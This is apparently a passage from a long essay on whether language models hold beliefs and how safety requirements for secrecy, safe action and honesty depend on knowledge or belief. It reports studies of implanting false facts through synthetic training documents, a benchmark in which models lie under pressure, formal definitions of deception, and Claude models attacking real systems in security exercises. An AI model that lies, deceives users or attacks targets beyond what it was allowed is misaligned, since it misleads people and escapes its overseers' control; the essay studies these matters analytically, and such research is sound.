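If a language model has a belief about some question, the belief should show up in many different answers and decisions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models. In each of their cases, the model reads some information that leaves a yes-or-no fact uncertain. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

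- The model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- The model reads what one player has seen in a game of Werewolf, in which the players try to find out who has the hidden role of werewolf. The unknown fact is whether a particular player is one.
- The model reads the description of a social science experiment, and the unknown fact is whether the average result was higher in condition A than in condition B.

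Smolin and Wilder gave the model 16 prompts about each case. In three, they asked how likely the fact was, as a number, on a five-point verbal scale and as a choice between five ranges. In one, they asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 combined four levels of required confidence with three ways of expressing them. For example, in one prompt they told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10%. In another, they told it that missing a sick patient was nine times as bad as screening a healthy one. In a third, they offered a bet that won nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. If the probability is *p*, the bet gains 9*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is above 10%. An agent that cares only about average outcomes should therefore make the same decision under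 all three prompts.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 outputs. Given *z*, the outputs are independent of one another, so *z* has to account for everything they have in common. This would rule out nothing if the outputs could depend on *z* in any way at all, because the digits of one number could record all 16 answers separately. Smolin and Wilder therefore required that a higher *z* always make a "yes" more likely:

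logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(*z*), with βⱼ > 0.

Here *a*ⱼ = 1 means that the model answers "yes" to decision *j*, and logit(*p*) is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The two constants determine the degree of belief at which "yes" becomes more likely than "no", and βⱼ also determines how sharply the model switches there. For the prompt that asks for a numerical probability, they assumed that the average answer equals *z*, which puts *z* on the usual scale of probabilities.

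Suppose our vehicle also has a horn that sounds exactly when the second sensor reads 1. At (1, 0) it brakes silently, and at (0, 1) it sounds the horn without braking. No single degree of belief in an obstacle can explain both actions, because the action that required the stronger belief would never occur without the other. Similarly, the 13 decisions allow 2¹³ = 8,192 patterns of answers, but a model that switched at a fixed degree of belief for each decision could produce at most 14 of them.

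Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from some of the cases and made predictions for others. They inferred *z* from a model's three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get 50%, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two numbers instead of one, or more flexible curves, didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

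For the most capable models, the predictions also remained accurate when the statistical model was tested on a wording of the decision, or an entire domain, that it had not been fitted to. This makes it less likely that the formula reflects only regularities in particular prompts.

For the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, but for weak models it was a much poorer summary. Smolin and Wilder also compared the degree of belief at which models switched to "yes" with the level the prompt specified. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they show, came close to the specified level under all three wordings. Weaker models often required more confidence when the decision was a bet. Smolin and Wilder still think it is useful to credit these models with degrees of belief, because the models' answers rise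 and fall together, but not with beliefs held directly as probabilities.

The results are good evidence that a capable model's answers about one case fit together, but not that its beliefs about different matters do, because each case has its own *z* and nothing connects them. A much simpler system could also pass the test in one domain. For example, a medical risk calculator that adds up points for age and blood pressure, and compares the total with a threshold for each decision, would fit the formula perfectly. But the calculator's own formula explains its behaviour more simply, and no such formula covers kidney disease, Werewolf and social science.

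### Assuming rationality without omniscience

A perfectly rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so assuming rationality risks bringing back logical omniscience. Jago's *Belief and Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a first-year logic exam. If students were perfectly rational, we would expect those who believe they should answer the questions truthfully to do very well, yet few students get full marks.

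Dennett answers that we should start from perfect rationality and revise downwards as circumstances require. Jago asks how we should make those revisions. One proposal, based on work by Hintikka, measures competence by how many nested quantifiers (phrases such as "for every" and "there is") an agent can handle. But an agent with no competence in this sense would still believe every consequence that needs only "and", "or" and "not". The rules and clues of a sudoku can be written with those words alone, so the agent would believe the solution. People also reason better about some subjects than others. A mathematician who has spent months on one theorem may believe very complicated things about it but overlook easier ones elsewhere.

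Jago instead proposes building up the set of beliefs we ascribe to an agent, starting with the statements that its actions and expressed opinions show it to accept, and adding what it has directly observed. Then we add what it could infer in δ steps, where δ is the smallest number of steps needed to explain the behaviour we are interested in. If someone takes an umbrella, we may need to suppose that she inferred from the black clouds that it would probably rain, but not that she believes every tautology. For a program with explicit rules of inference, we can look up which steps to allow, but nobody has a list of such rules for a trained network.

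Smolin and Wilder's test avoids omniscience more simply, because the only rationality it requires is that a stronger belief make certain decisions more likely. A model that gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that 89 is the smaller prime factor of 8,633, and bets accordingly, can pass the test even though the claim is a mathematical truth. Interpretationists can therefore do without closure under logical consequence, but they then lose the ability to predict what a model will conclude from its beliefs.

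### Evidence from the world

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can update them appropriately on evidence from that world. A bare language model, consisting of an architecture and weights, only predicts which words are likely to follow others. It may predict "Burundi" after "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but Shanahan thinks this is different from knowing where Burundi is. The model can equally well predict "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle", where there is no fact to know.

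Shanahan accepts that it at least makes sense to ask whether a whole system built around the model has beliefs. He answers no for a simple chatbot, because it can't check what it says against anything outside itself. He finds the intentional stance more compelling for a system that consults outside sources and corrects itself, but recommends caution even about robots.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, answer a related argument by the philosopher Grace Helton. Helton holds that a state is a belief only if its owner ought to change it given strong counter-evidence, and that nobody ought to do what they can't do. Since a model's weights stay fixed after training, one might infer that it has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models can learn from examples and corrections in their prompts without their weights changing. The model loses what it learned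 when the conversation ends, but people also forget things.

This reply shows that models can update in response to a prompt, but a prompt need not contain evidence from the world. Today's agents get such evidence when, for instance, they run a program and read the error message. Shanahan's condition requires only an ability to update. The unnamed research model in Anthropic's assessment had that ability, though it was slow to recognise that its target was real.

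### Does a language model aim at the truth?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, grant that a model's internal states represent the world but doubt that all such states are beliefs. They note that we can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know anything about wildlife. Under the definition of *K*, however, the snow does have this knowledge. Representation is also not enough for belief. There is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, but if I falsely believe it, my belief is defective, because truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs.

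Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, sets a different standard. If a false picture of the world helps the model predict the text, that picture does what it is supposed to do. Hofweber and colleagues therefore conclude that models with only this training generally have no beliefs. Later training that rewards truthful answers can give the same representations a new purpose and so turn them into beliefs. Input from a camera, or training text selected for its truth, might do the same. They acknowledge a difficulty with the rewards, since human raters reward answers they think are true, whether or not they are.

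An interpretationist would deny that purpose is important. Suppose two networks had the same weights, one through training for truthfulness and the other through an extraordinary accident. They would respond identically to every prompt, so ascribing the same beliefs to both would predict their behaviour equally well. This seems the right result if we ascribe beliefs to predict behaviour. Purpose is still useful when behaviour fits several interpretations, as it did for the controller's brake.

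Hofweber and colleagues also propose a measure of how strongly a model believes a proposition *p*. They ask "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways to agree, *as*(*p*), and all the ways to disagree, *ds*(*p*). The strength of belief is then

*cr*(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*)).

If a model agrees with probability 0.6, disagrees with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoids the question, it believes *p* to degree 0.75. They warn that this won't work for models that can lie. Smolin and Wilder's measure also uses decisions, so it depends less on any one answer, but it would also fail for a model that kept up a lie in all 16 outputs.

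Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models represent the world but leave open whether they have beliefs, because beliefs also have to guide action. As evidence for belief, they point to coding agents, which divide a task into smaller goals, run tests and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes things about the code and wants to meet the user's specification. Their reasons for doubt are that users set the agent's goals, that each session starts without memories of the last, and that the agent's apparent goals may be a patchwork of tendencies from different stages of training.

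Having goals set by users doesn't seem to be a great obstacle to having beliefs, since an employee can have beliefs while pursuing a manager's goals. A lack of lasting memory doesn't rule out beliefs either, since people with amnesia have them. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat is instability. If a slight change in wording makes a model behave very differently, no set of beliefs and desires will predict its behaviour well. Smolin and Wilder's results ease this worry for the strongest models, whose decisions hardly depended on the framing. But all their prompts asked for single decisions, so the results don't show how stable an agent's beliefs are over a long task.

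### The weights, the conversation or the persona

One response to instability is to say that each conversation produces a separate agent. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model may want to write poetry in one session and win at chess in another, with beliefs and desires that explain its behaviour well in each. Alternatively, there may be one agent throughout that has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

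Smolin and Wilder measured how much the conversation affects the probabilities given by two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning without asking it for a number. They then continued each piece five separate times, each time asking for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. The model's degree of belief therefore changed while it reasoned, although the change could be small if the answers to a case were all close together.

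They also tested whether answers given after one piece of reasoning could predict answers given after another. They usually could to some extent, but answers that followed the same reasoning were generally better predictors, sometimes much better. So the weights and the conversation both matter, and it seems sensible to attribute beliefs that all conversations share to the weights, and any other belief to the single conversation where it appears. For example, the Claude model that treated its surroundings as a simulation had the same weights as the instances that judged most of the same outputs to be real.

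A third candidate is a persona, a character that a model can take on in many conversations, such as a helpful assistant. Smolin and Wilder mention personas but didn't test them. Someone could test them with the same method, by checking whether answers predict one another better within a persona than between personas. But even if the answers did, the model might only be playing a part.

### Playing a part and implanted facts

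An actor playing a doctor may tell another actor "You have measles", and act as if it were true for the whole play, without believing it. Interpretationists can reply that the actor's behaviour fits this belief only on stage, since he doesn't warn the other actor's family after the play. If someone never dropped a part under any circumstances, their behaviour would fit belief at least as well as pretence. To tell whether a model is playing a part, we should therefore look for circumstances in which it stops.

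Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false facts they had implanted, such as that cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They used three methods, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. The first was a system prompt written to be as convincing as possible. The second, mechanistic editing, changed the weights that store particular associations. The third was to train the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, from a world where the false fact is true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

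Slocum and colleagues first tested whether the model used the false fact when the prompt didn't mention it. For the cake example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompting and synthetic documents both worked well on these tests, except for the most absurd facts. Mechanistic editing mostly failed. The Eiffel Tower edit may therefore be an unusually successful case, though it only changed a city, while Slocum and colleagues implanted more complicated stories.

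The prompted models behaved more like actors. When Slocum and colleagues told them that they had been trained on something false and should say what they actually believed, they often went back to the true fact. They also often gave in when another model argued against the false fact over four turns. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept to the false fact in both tests, and some tried to persuade their opponent. Slocum and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, on six false facts. Having it think critically for up to 1,200 tokens had almost no effect on whether it kept to them.

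If believers must respond to evidence, as Shanahan says, then resisting a challenge is an odd sign of belief, because a model that defends 450 °F for baking cakes against good arguments is responding badly to evidence. Telling the model to say what it actually believes is a better test of whether it is playing a part, because someone who is only acting can obey without learning anything new about cakes. This test isn't perfect, since the warning about false training was true of these models and gave them some reason for doubt.

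Slocum and colleagues also trained ordinary truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the implanted facts. The probes mostly classed the false facts as true and the original facts as false, whether the false facts were implanted by prompting or with synthetic documents. They therefore missed a difference between the two methods that appeared as soon as someone challenged the models. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on implanted facts in a smaller model, and these picked out most of the false ones. They failed only on the most plausible facts implanted with synthetic documents, including all those about events after the model's original training. But a probe can pick out a false fact even when the model believes it. The synthetic documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of that.

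Some of the most absurd facts produced behaviour that fits no single belief. One model, trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly said the law was false. We could say that it believes different things in different tasks, or that it has no definite belief about gravity. Either way, someone who tested it on only one of these tasks would have predicted the wrong answer on the other.

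## Which safety requirements need knowledge and which need belief

A safety requirement usually describes what a machine may do without mentioning what it knows or believes, but it often depends on one of the two. A vehicle that may move only when the way is clear needs ascribed knowledge that the way is clear, regardless of its beliefs. A rule that a chatbot may not lie depends instead on the chatbot's beliefs, which ascribed knowledge can't replace.

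### Acting only when the way is clear

*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) gives the example of a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank, so it turns her away. The requirement mentions only her balance, not what the machine knows. But a machine that paid her without knowing her balance would also pay a customer with an empty account in some other possible situation.

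Moses calls the general rule the knowledge of preconditions principle. If an agent performs an action only when φ is true, then it knows φ whenever it performs the action. The proof assumes that the agent's local state determines whether it acts:

1. Suppose the agent acts at some point without knowing φ.
2. By the definition of *K*, φ is false at another point where the agent has the same local state.
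3. Since its local state is the same, the agent acts there too.
4. So it acts at a point where φ is false, which contradicts the assumption that it acts only when φ is true.

*K* works best here because the argument assumes nothing about what the agent computes or believes. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) states the principle for agents that follow deterministic protocols. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so their state doesn't determine what they do, but Moses notes that variants of the principle cover such agents. If φ doesn't depend on the random choice, we only have to change step 3. The agent might not act at the other point, but it could, so in some run it acts there and φ is still false.

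Suppose our two-sensor vehicle must not drive on unless the way is clear. The controller that stores only the first reading never knows that the way is clear, so however the brake is wired, it can't meet the requirement unless it always brakes. An engineer can work this out from the sensors and the memory before designing anything else.

The controller that stores both readings always knows whether there is an obstacle. It still drives into one when the readings are (0, 1), so *K*, though necessary for acting correctly, is not sufficient. Moses therefore gives the designer two tasks: to get the information to the agent and to make the agent detect that it has it. Our controller's designer did only the first. Adding a circuit that compares the readings would do the second.

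A designer might wrongly think that each sensor detects obstacles by itself, and make the vehicle brake when either reads 1. The vehicle then drives on only at (0, 0), where it knows that the way is clear, so it meets the requirement. It also brakes unnecessarily at (1, 1). The proof of safety is the same whether we say that the vehicle falsely believes there is an obstacle at (1, 1) or that it has no beliefs at all.

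The word "only" makes such requirements very strict. If the second sensor can jam at 0, an obstacle that should produce the readings (0, 1) can produce (0, 0) instead. The vehicle then no longer knows at (0, 0) that the way is clear, so it must not drive on with those readings either. Any real sensor can fail, so engineers have to exclude some faults from the model or accept a small probability of error.

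The principle also applies to the security exercises in which Claude models attacked real systems. Suppose a model is required to attack only simulated targets. If a simulation and a real network can produce the same text, a model that reads that text doesn't know whether its target is simulated. If it attacks, it breaks the requirement in some possible run, even if it sincerely believes the target is simulated. The engineers must then either make a real connection impossible or have the model stop instead of attacking.

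Agents that have to coordinate must know something about one another's knowledge. Suppose two robots must lift a pane of glass at exactly the same moment, and only if the area is clear. Moses proves that they need common knowledge that the area is clear, meaning both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Now suppose one agent may act only after another has acted, and the first to act does so only when φ is true. Then the second must know that the first knew φ, assuming that φ stays true once it is true and that agents remember having acted. An observer can check these conditions even if neither agent has any representation of the other.

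### Keeping a secret

Secrecy requires that someone lacks knowledge. Lomuscio and Penczek write the requirement for the dining cryptographers as a formula that combines knowledge with its absence:

odd ∧ ¬paidᵢ → AX( *K*ᵢ(⋁ⱼ≠ᵢ paidⱼ) ∧ ⋀ₖ≠ᵢ ¬*K*ᵢ paidₖ ).

AX means "in every possible next state", and the part with ¬*K*ᵢ requires that cryptographer *i* not know that any particular colleague paid.

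A lack of *K* is a strong guarantee because no amount of computing power can overcome it. It also limits what the agent can do. By the knowledge of preconditions principle, an agent that doesn't know who paid can't reliably accuse the payer and nobody else.

However, it doesn't protect against good guesses. Suppose the cryptographers' coins land heads 99% of the time. Ann didn't pay and sees two heads. Bob announces a mismatch and Carol a match. If the coin Ann can't see landed heads, Bob paid, and if it landed tails, Carol did. Ann doesn't know who paid, so the formula still holds. But if she initially thought Bob and Carol were equally likely to have paid, she can now be 99% sure it was Bob. The original protocol avoids this by using fair coins.

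A language model knows any secret in its prompt, in the sense of *K*, because different prompts almost always produce different states. If a company puts a password in the prompt and tells the model never to reveal it, the company could instead require that the user never learns the password, taking the text on the user's screen as the user's local state. This requirement is too easy to meet, because a model that samples from all possible tokens gives every text some probability, whatever the password is. Even if the model prints the password, the user doesn't strictly know that it is the right one. A useful requirement would limit how much the output can change the probabilities of different passwords, which *K* alone can't express.

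### Asserting only what one believes

Honesty concerns the relation between what a model asserts and what it believes, and *K* can't describe that relation because it guarantees truth. Consider a requirement that a model never assert φ when it knows that φ is false. When the prompt settles whether φ is true, the model knows that φ is false whenever it is false, so the requirement forbids all false statements about such facts, including honest mistakes. A model that miscalculates and sincerely gives 91 as the smaller prime factor of 8,633 would break the requirement, while one that miscalculates in the same way but gives the correct answer, 89, in order to mislead the user would satisfy it.

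Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a formal definition from earlier work by Ward and others. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. Agent *S* deceives agent *T* about φ if three conditions hold:

- *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision.
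- *T* believes φ, and φ is false.
- *S* does not believe φ.

Intention also has a behavioural test. Roughly, *S* intends an outcome if *S* would be content to choose a different policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

In their first example, *S* is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only *S* can see which. *S* chooses whether to defend or retreat, and *T* sees this choice and decides whether to attack. *T* wants to attack only if *S* is weak. *S* gets two points if *T* doesn't attack, and one point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The best policy for *S* is always to defend, and *T* then attacks only if *S* retreats. When *S* is weak, *T* holds back exactly as if it had seen that *S* was strong, so *T* falsely believes that *S* is strong, and *S* caused this belief intentionally.

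Under this definition, a weak *S* doesn't believe that it is weak, even though it has seen that it is, because it would defend whether it was weak or strong. A rule against asserting what one believes to be false would therefore not cover a bluffer who always bluffs. The definition of deception covers this bluffer because it requires only that *S* not believe φ. The definition also applies only to systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects, which excludes our hard-wired controller.

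Because the definition concerns only behaviour, a program can check whether it is met by going through every possible setting of a small game. Sahbane and colleagues used this check during training to reject deceptive policies, and in both of their games the agent learned the best honest policy. They call the examples simplistic and warn that checking every setting might become intractable in realistic problems.

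In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure a language model's beliefs by asking it questions. Each of their 1,500 examples contains a proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to make a false statement about it. They also ask the model about the proposition neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief *B*. Another language model identifies the statement *S* that the model made under pressure. This lets them measure lying separately from inaccuracy. The model lied if *S* differs from *B*, and it was inaccurate if *B* differs from the truth.

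Among 27 models available in early 2025, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The ten models listed in the paper lied in 27% to 63% of examples. As a check, the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its role, whether it had lied, and its answers agreed with the benchmark in 84% of cases.

The correlation with honesty may be partly an artefact. When a model's neutral answers are inconsistent, Ren and colleagues record it as having no belief, so it can't count as lying. They found that larger models give consistent answers more often, so these models have more recorded beliefs that they could lie about. A model that told the same lie in its neutral answers would count as honest but mistaken.

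The benchmark also assumes that a model under pressure still believes what it said without pressure. Ren and colleagues made that assumption more plausible by avoiding prompts that offer new evidence. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to role-play.

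In one category of MASK, the prompt privately gives the model the relevant facts and encourages it to give the user a false account. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that this category has no belief questions because the facts are already in the context. MASK thus treats the information in the prompt as the model's belief. This is reasonable when the prompt states a fact outright, but it would be wrong for a fact the model has to work out, like the factors of a number.

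*Telling FIBS* (October 2026) makes a similar distinction. It tests probes as detectors of "knowing falsehoods", meaning responses that assert at least one statement that the model, given everything that came before the response, believes to be false. It concedes that whether a model believes something is difficult to say in general. The evidence of belief is sometimes in the transcript and sometimes elsewhere, such as in training that instilled the belief. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asks models how likely their answers are to be correct and how firmly they would defend them, but treats neither report as direct evidence of an internal belief.

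A safety requirement could avoid referring to the model's beliefs. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effects, as signals that systematically give the receiver false beliefs and so change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. This is easier to test when the receiver is a person, because we have better ways of measuring people's beliefs than a model's. But the requirement is then about influence rather than honesty, so a model that sincerely overrated its own advice and gained users as a result could violate it.

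### What survives in a simpler model

A verifier usually replaces the real system with a simpler model that can do everything the real system does and possibly more. *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) gives the standard result for requirements about time. If a requirement about all possible histories holds in the simpler model, it also holds in the real system, because every history of the real system has a counterpart in the simpler model.

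*Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies* (2014) extends this result to *K*. Each state of the real system needs a partner in the simpler model, and several real states may share a partner. The basic facts in the requirement must have the same truth values in a real state and its partner, and every step of the real system must have a matching step in the simpler model. Also, if an agent has the same local state in two real states *s* and *s′*, it must have the same local state in *s*'s partner and some partner of *s′*.

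Suppose the agent knows a basic fact φ in the partner of *s*. For any real state *s′* that the agent can't distinguish from *s*, some partner of *s′* lies in the agent's information cell in the simpler model, so φ is true at that partner and therefore at *s′*. This means the agent also knows φ at *s* in the real system, where fewer situations could make φ false.

A lack of knowledge in the simpler model doesn't carry over to the real system, for the same reason. If the simpler model includes a run in which the second sensor jams at 1 on a clear road, the controller that stores both readings no longer knows of the obstacle at (0, 1). But if the sensor can't jam in reality, the real controller does know. If the obstacle were a secret, the verifier would have proved that the controller never learns of it, even though the real controller does.

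Computer scientists met this problem in refinement, the process of developing a specification into a working program, and *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) calls it the "refinement paradox". Suppose a specification allows a device to display 0 or 1, whatever the value of a secret bit. A device that always displays the secret bit satisfies the specification, but anyone who knows how the device works can read the secret. *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework* (Kammüller, 2024) gives conditions under which a refinement is secure, and *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) requires refinements to preserve the conditions from which security follows. So verifiers can prove secrecy with a simpler model, but they also need to prove that the model relates to the real system in a way that preserves secrecy.

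Belief in a plausibility model is more fragile, since removing one situation can reverse it. In the simpler model, the same stored pair (0, 1) is compatible with two situations: an obstacle, or a clear road with a jammed sensor. If the modeller ranks the jam as more plausible, the controller believes that the way is clear and doesn't believe that there is an obstacle. But if the jam can't occur in the real system, only the obstacle remains, so both results reverse there: the controller believes that there is an obstacle and doesn't believe that the way is clear.

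An answer is easier to handle, because whether a model answers "yes" at some point is a basic fact that a verifier can keep in the simpler model. The table shows what then carries over to the real system.

| Proved in the simpler model | Holds in the real system? |
|---|---|
| The agent knows φ | yes |
| The agent does not know φ | not necessarily |
| The agent believes φ, by plausibility | not necessarily |
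| The agent does not believe φ, by plausibility | not necessarily |
| Whenever the agent answers "yes", it knows φ | yes |
| Whenever the agent knows φ, it answers "yes" | not necessarily |

Because of the last row, a verifier can't use a simpler model to prove that the controller brakes whenever it knows of an obstacle. A simplified controller without the second reading meets this requirement, but the real one doesn't. The verifier can instead prove that the controller brakes whenever there *is* an obstacle. That result carries over to the real controller, and it implies the original requirement because the controller can only know of an obstacle that exists.

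### Joining knowledge to belief

To infer what a system believes from what it knows, or the reverse, an engineer needs a measure of belief and a proof that the measure is sound and complete. Let *B*φ mean that the system answers "yes" when asked about φ in a fixed way, or that a validated probe gives "yes". The measure is sound if *B*φ implies *K*φ and complete if *K*φ implies *B*φ. No realistic system will meet both conditions for every fact and every input, so the engineer must state the set of inputs *D* that the proof covers.

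Both conditions hold if the system's answers are correct throughout *D*, meaning that it answers "yes" exactly when φ is true. Suppose it answers "yes" on an input in *D*. At every point where it has the same local state, its input is also in *D* and it gives the same answer, so φ is true at all of these points and the system knows φ. Conversely, if the system knows φ, then φ is true, so it answers "yes".

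The access control paper has a lemma of this form, in which permission to read a database entry plays the role of *D*. When a user has that permission, the user's local state contains an exact copy of the entry, so the user knows whether the entry is true.

This argument requires that the local state determine whether the input is in *D*. For example, if *D* consists of the cases where the second sensor reads 0, the controller brakes in *D* exactly when there is an obstacle. If it stores both readings, it therefore knows there is an obstacle whenever it brakes in *D*. But if it stores only the first reading, it can't distinguish (1, 0) from (1, 1), which is outside *D*, so it brakes correctly at (1, 0) without knowing that there is an obstacle. This is less of a problem for a language model, because the prompt is part of its state and *D* can be a set of prompts.

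An engineer can sometimes prove the conditions by testing every case. Suppose *D* contains one prompt for each number below 10,000, asking in a fixed wording whether the number is prime. If the engineer makes the model's computation repeatable and the model answers every prompt correctly, this proves the conditions for *D*. The proof doesn't cover larger numbers or other wordings, and the equivalence fails if the model gets any prompt in *D* wrong.

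The proof also does not show that the measure measures belief. The non-linear probe of the controller's memory meets both conditions in all four cases, even though the controller never compares its readings. An engineer therefore needs experimental evidence that the system uses the information the probe extracts.

Choosing a measure of belief is harder for honesty requirements. If we measure belief by the model's answers, the two conditions can hold only where those answers are true, so *D* can't include any prompt where the model lies in answer to the question itself. An engineer could prove the conditions for neutral prompts, but would then have to assume, as MASK does, that the belief persists under pressure. A probe could in principle stay correct while the model lies, so it is the better candidate here, even though truth probes can fail.

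### How far verification of neural agents has come

*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) adapts interpreted systems to agents that perceive through a trained network and choose actions by ordinary program rules. An agent's local state consists of its private memory and the network's latest output. The networks use ReLU, so they are piecewise linear. A program can therefore turn the question "Can the requirement fail within *k* steps?" into linear inequalities, some with integer variables, and pass them to a standard solver. The answer is exact, but the number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of agents and steps.

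They tested the method on two aircraft with collision-avoidance systems. Each system has nine networks with seven hidden layers of 45 units, and issues one of nine advisories every second. One requirement was that a pilot has a strategy to ensure the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically after *k* seconds. The language for such requirements can express what a group of agents could bring about, but it has no operator for knowledge.

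Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, 2025) extended this kind of verification to several agents whose networks have memory, and to requirements with no time limit, such as that an agent always stays in a safe region. They prove that no algorithm can decide all requirements without a time limit, so their procedures sometimes return "unknown". The problem is decidable with a time limit, and they report that their methods are up to ten times faster than earlier ones.

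Their small example shows how a simpler model can lose the precision needed to confirm a requirement. A network with memory receives two numbers between 0 and 1 at each step, and its output must never exceed 2. A fast method tracks only the lowest and highest value that each quantity could have. Its upper bound on the output is 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three, so it can't confirm the requirement at the third step. An exact analysis shows that the output is always 0, so the requirement holds.

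Hosseini and colleagues' requirements concern only the environment. They write that adding the agents' hidden states to the logic would be trivial, but that they aren't interested in reasoning about them. Adding *K* would be harder, because it requires comparing runs, and their requirements describe only one run at a time. To show that an agent doesn't know φ, a verifier would have to find two runs that leave the network in the same hidden state, with φ false in one of them. It could do this by putting two copies of the whole system into one list of inequalities, but the problem would be much larger.

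Verifiers can already check *K* in ordinary programs. *Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2022) verifies programs that test what agents know before choosing an action. It translates questions about knowledge into first-order logic, which automatic solvers can often handle, and applies the method to the dining cryptographers problem. But someone has to write these programs in a language with explicit variables and specify which agents can see each one.

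Other work combines networks with logical rules. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) checks the robustness of systems that pass a network's outputs to a probabilistic reasoner. This check also does not refer to what the system knows.

These methods leave a lot unproved about systems like language models and driverless cars. The aircraft networks have a few hundred hidden units each, while language models have billions of weights and an attention mechanism that is not made up of linear pieces. A proof also covers only the environment the engineer wrote down, and the requirements concern quantities such as altitude, which have an obvious place in the equations. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026) identifies the lack of meaningful abstractions as the fundamental constraint on verifying robots and vehicles, and calls end-to-end verification computationally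 intractable.

It proposes putting a layer of symbols between perception and planning, and verifying each part assuming the others work correctly. For the Cruise car, such a proof might show that the planner keeps the car still whenever the perception software reports a person underneath. The proof would assume that the software reports a person whenever one is there. Support for that assumption would still depend on testing, because nobody has a formula that picks out the camera images in which a person's legs are visible.
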